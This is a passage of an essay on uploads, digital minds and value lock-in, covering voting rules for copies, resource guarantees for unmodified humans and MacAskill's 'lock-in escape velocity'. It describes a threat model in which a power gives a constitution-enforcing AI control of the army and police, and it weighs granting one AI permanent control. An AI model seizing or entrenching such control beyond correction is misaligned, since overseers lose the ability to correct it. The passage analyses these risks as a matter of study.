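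Competition could also reduce the number of separate people. Uploads might exchange skills and memories directly, and a group that merged would spend less effort on explaining, bargaining and checking up on one another. Some variety would probably survive. In nature, a predator that becomes too successful runs short of prey, which leaves room for other ways of life. Where competition is mild, people can also keep traits that bring them no advantage. A merged mind might contain thousands of specialists with different memories, but if the whole could rewrite any of them at will, it would dominate them in Pettit's sense, however much they differed. An agency-preserving AI could let people share memories while ensuring that each member of a group could leave with her mind intact.

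### When values stop changing

Dearnaley feared that an AI that follows human values would let them wander indefinitely, but the philosopher William MacAskill is more concerned that they might stop changing too soon. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that values have kept changing partly because people die, cannot decide exactly what the next generation will value, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. New technology could remove all these limits. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

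Self-modification could have a similar effect without a dictator. In MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot makes himself unable to doubt his faith, and a political extremist makes himself permanently loyal to a party. Ordinary people might face strong pressure to make themselves permanently abhor whatever their community condemns. Some preferences would also persist because the people who have them want to keep them. For example, a man who wants to obey his religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to ask the AI to change him back.

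An AI would refuse the zealot's request if it rejected any edit that leaves a person permanently unable to want it reversed. The case for refusing him is stronger if he might hold power for thousands of years, because other people would have to live with his certainty. But if the AI considers each request separately, it could still approve an edit that makes a person only slightly less open to persuasion. If everyone had that edit, few people would be left to persuade the rest.

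Designing new beings could lock in values even if nobody edited an existing mind. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may also depend on this generational turnover. If parents could choose their children's moral views, they might pass on the prejudices of their time along with its insights. A dictator who could design his subjects to adore him would not need to monitor them.

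Institutions could last too. Forethought's essay summarises an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that advanced AI could preserve values and enforce them indefinitely. A dominant power would proceed as follows:

1. It writes down its values in a constitution.
2. It builds an AI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it.
3. It gives that AI control over the army and the police, or builds military and police machines that obey the constitution.
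4. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
5. It restarts the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted.

The last step would be like bringing back the people who wrote the US constitution whenever judges disagreed about what they meant. MacAskill thinks digital minds could keep exactly the same values, perhaps for millions of years.

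He adds that a government wouldn't need this technology at the start. If its leaders could secure power for 10 years, they could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods would cover more than 10,000 years. The idea depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

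People have often tried to make their values permanent, and almost all of them have failed, which is an objection to the idea that values could become permanent in future. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still comes to rest. The analogy fairly shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that values are starting to settle. MacAskill also estimates, as a personal judgement, that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the future could be.

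Exact copying may preserve a group's values less well than it seems to. A restarted original would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and whoever briefed it could influence its verdict. Briefing several copies differently would help, but they might disagree. A group that fixed its values could also lose ground to a rival that kept learning. MacAskill accepts that lock-in is more likely if one power dominates the world, or if defence becomes so much easier than attack that nobody can take anything from anyone else.

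Lock-in can also protect people. A permanent ban on slavery would lock in a value, but few people would object to it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend against making many specific permanent choices early on, especially changes that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. An AI could follow this advice by keeping very little fixed beyond people's ability to change their minds. It should be careful with safeguards against drift for the same reason. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could veto later changes to it. If everyone's saved version came from the same decade, this would amount to the posthumous veto that Dearnaley objected to.

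### Votes and money for copies

Copying distorted the AI's measure of power, and it would distort elections in a similar way. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters supports rent control by 600 votes to 400. If a landlord on the losing side then makes 201 copies of himself, who all vote as he does, his side wins by 601 votes to 600.

| Rule | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A full vote for every copy | 601 to 600 against | Anyone rich enough can buy a majority |
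| One vote per original | 600 to 400 in favour | 201 people have no say in the laws they live under |
| One vote shared by the original and his copies | 600 to 400 in favour | Each has about 0.005 of a vote, even after their lives diverge |
| Full votes, but he may make only one copy | 600 to 401 in favour | The state has to police copying |

Giving one vote to each original seems the least fair of these rules. It also fails if the scan destroys the original, since nobody would then have the vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests having copies share a vote as one way to stop people deciding elections by paying to copy themselves. Sharing a vote works well at first, when the copies have nearly identical views and interests. It becomes harder to defend after fifty years, when their interests may differ, for example because some rent their homes and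 others own them.

Limits on copying avoid creating second-class citizens, but they require the state to know what is running on every powerful computer, including private ones. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* proposes a digital inspector that could search a computer, report any crime, and then discard its own memories of everything else.

It may be best to combine these rules. A new copy could begin with a share of its original's vote and receive a full vote after twenty years, with a quota on the total number of copies. The twenty years would have to be calendar years, because an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through twenty years in about a week. The quota would also have to cover minds designed to agree with their creator, since they would be just as useful to the creator as copies.

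All four rules assume that officials can count minds, which would be difficult if uploads merged and split every hour. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues more broadly that Bostrom and Shulman adapt human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights will no longer apply. This criticism is serious for any permanent constitution, but less so for rules meant for the first few decades, when most voters would still have one body each.

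Population growth can exhaust equal payments more easily than equal votes. If a fund splits £1 million a month equally among 1,000 people, each receives £1,000. If the number of claimants then doubles every month, each receives less than £1 after ten months. Paying according to benefit would be even worse for biological humans, because uploads may be much cheaper to run. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the money that would keep a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

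They suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could do what digital minds can. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. Similar rules for uploads would therefore not discriminate against them for being digital. An AI could also apply the principle of shared votes to money. Copies would divide their original's entitlement, so nobody would make copies just to collect more. The original would still need to set aside enough for each copy to live on.

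*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the strength of one individual's claim with the combined weight of many. This matters when resources are scarce. If 10,000 uploads each need a little electricity to stay alive, none of them has a stronger claim to it than Ruth, who needs it to run her hospital bed. Someone who adds the claims together will still cut Ruth off, while someone who compares them one at a time may not.

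### What the AI owes people who stay unmodified

An agency-preserving AI cannot promise that people who decline enhancement will keep their old position in society, because that would give them a veto over everyone else's choices. But if refusing enhancement leaves a person destitute and without influence, she hardly has a choice. The AI therefore owes unmodified people enough resources and protection to pursue their own goals, and enough influence that others cannot simply take those resources and protections away.

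The economists disagree about how secure such people would be. *The Age of Em* describes humans living comfortably on the margins of an upload society. Caplan, in his Econlib post, replies that "margins" is the wrong word for people who would be fabulously wealthy and own most of the economy. But he doubts that they would keep their wealth. He estimates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent a year, because fast uploads could live through millennia in one human year. At that rate, the risk over five years is about 92 per cent. The calculation assumes that each generation decides independently, and Caplan himself expects uploads to be too docile to rebel. Still, it shows why a protection that seems adequate over a human lifetime may be too weak for a society that runs faster.

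Unmodified people could live in separate communities. They would not have to compete for jobs with enhanced neighbours, and their children could grow up without daily pressure to change. But a child might want an enhancement that the community forbids, and an AI that protects agency would have to let her leave. Hanson opposes segregating uploads because he expects uploads to increase total wealth, so that everyone could do better by accepting them or, at worst, taxing them. Separation also would not protect a community from a neighbour that grew a thousand times richer and wanted its land.

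Guaranteed resources would help people wherever they live. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more from each unit: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think the last option would be nearly ideal for both groups, because advanced technology could make even a tiny share enormous. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be worth 100 times today's economy. Their later *Propositions* suggest that existing humanity might control a larger share, such as 10 per cent, and that everyone should have a fantastically good life and the option to become posthuman.

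Wealth on that scale would satisfy most of Ruth's material needs, but it wouldn't give her back her influence. If she wants to change how her city treats tenants, she needs others to listen, and they may find an unmodified woman slow and ill-informed. The AI could help by explaining her opponents' arguments in terms she can follow and by reserving some decisions, such as those about her own neighbourhood, for the people who live there.

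Limits on the pace of change would give her time to learn how enhanced people live before she had to decide. They would also slow the competition that puts people who decline at a disadvantage. As with waiting periods, the AI should make exceptions for people who are dying. Limits set in calendar time would also feel far longer to fast uploads, since one running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would experience an eight-week wait as about 150 years.

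### Which protections need one AI in control

A country that could inspect the computers within its borders could introduce shared votes there without a single AI controlling the world. It would find it harder to limit the pace of change, because a rival that ignored the limits might soon outgrow it. Nearly everyone would have to comply with those limits, but only for as long as people wanted the extra time.

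Separate communities need protection for as long as they exist. One AI could provide it, and so could several powers that each stood to lose too much by attacking. A guarantee of resources depends most on lasting control, because somebody has to uphold it against minds that outnumber and outthink the people it protects. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority of them want to uphold it. Critics might object to designing minds to consent, as they would to designing children that way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that anyone who builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and could do so without creating inner conflict.

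Giving an AI permanent control would itself be a form of lock-in. If its makers had misunderstood agency, nobody could correct the mistake. People could reduce this danger by giving the AI authority over only a few protections, for a fixed term that would end unless they renewed it. But if digital minds had most of the votes when the term ended, they could decide not to renew everyone else's protections.

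Rival groups could instead build a joint AI to enforce a treaty between them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other, and they suggest that the less capable side should design the AI and the more capable side inspect it. In a treaty with enhanced people, unmodified people would design the AI, and they would need to start while they could still build one capable of enforcing the treaty.
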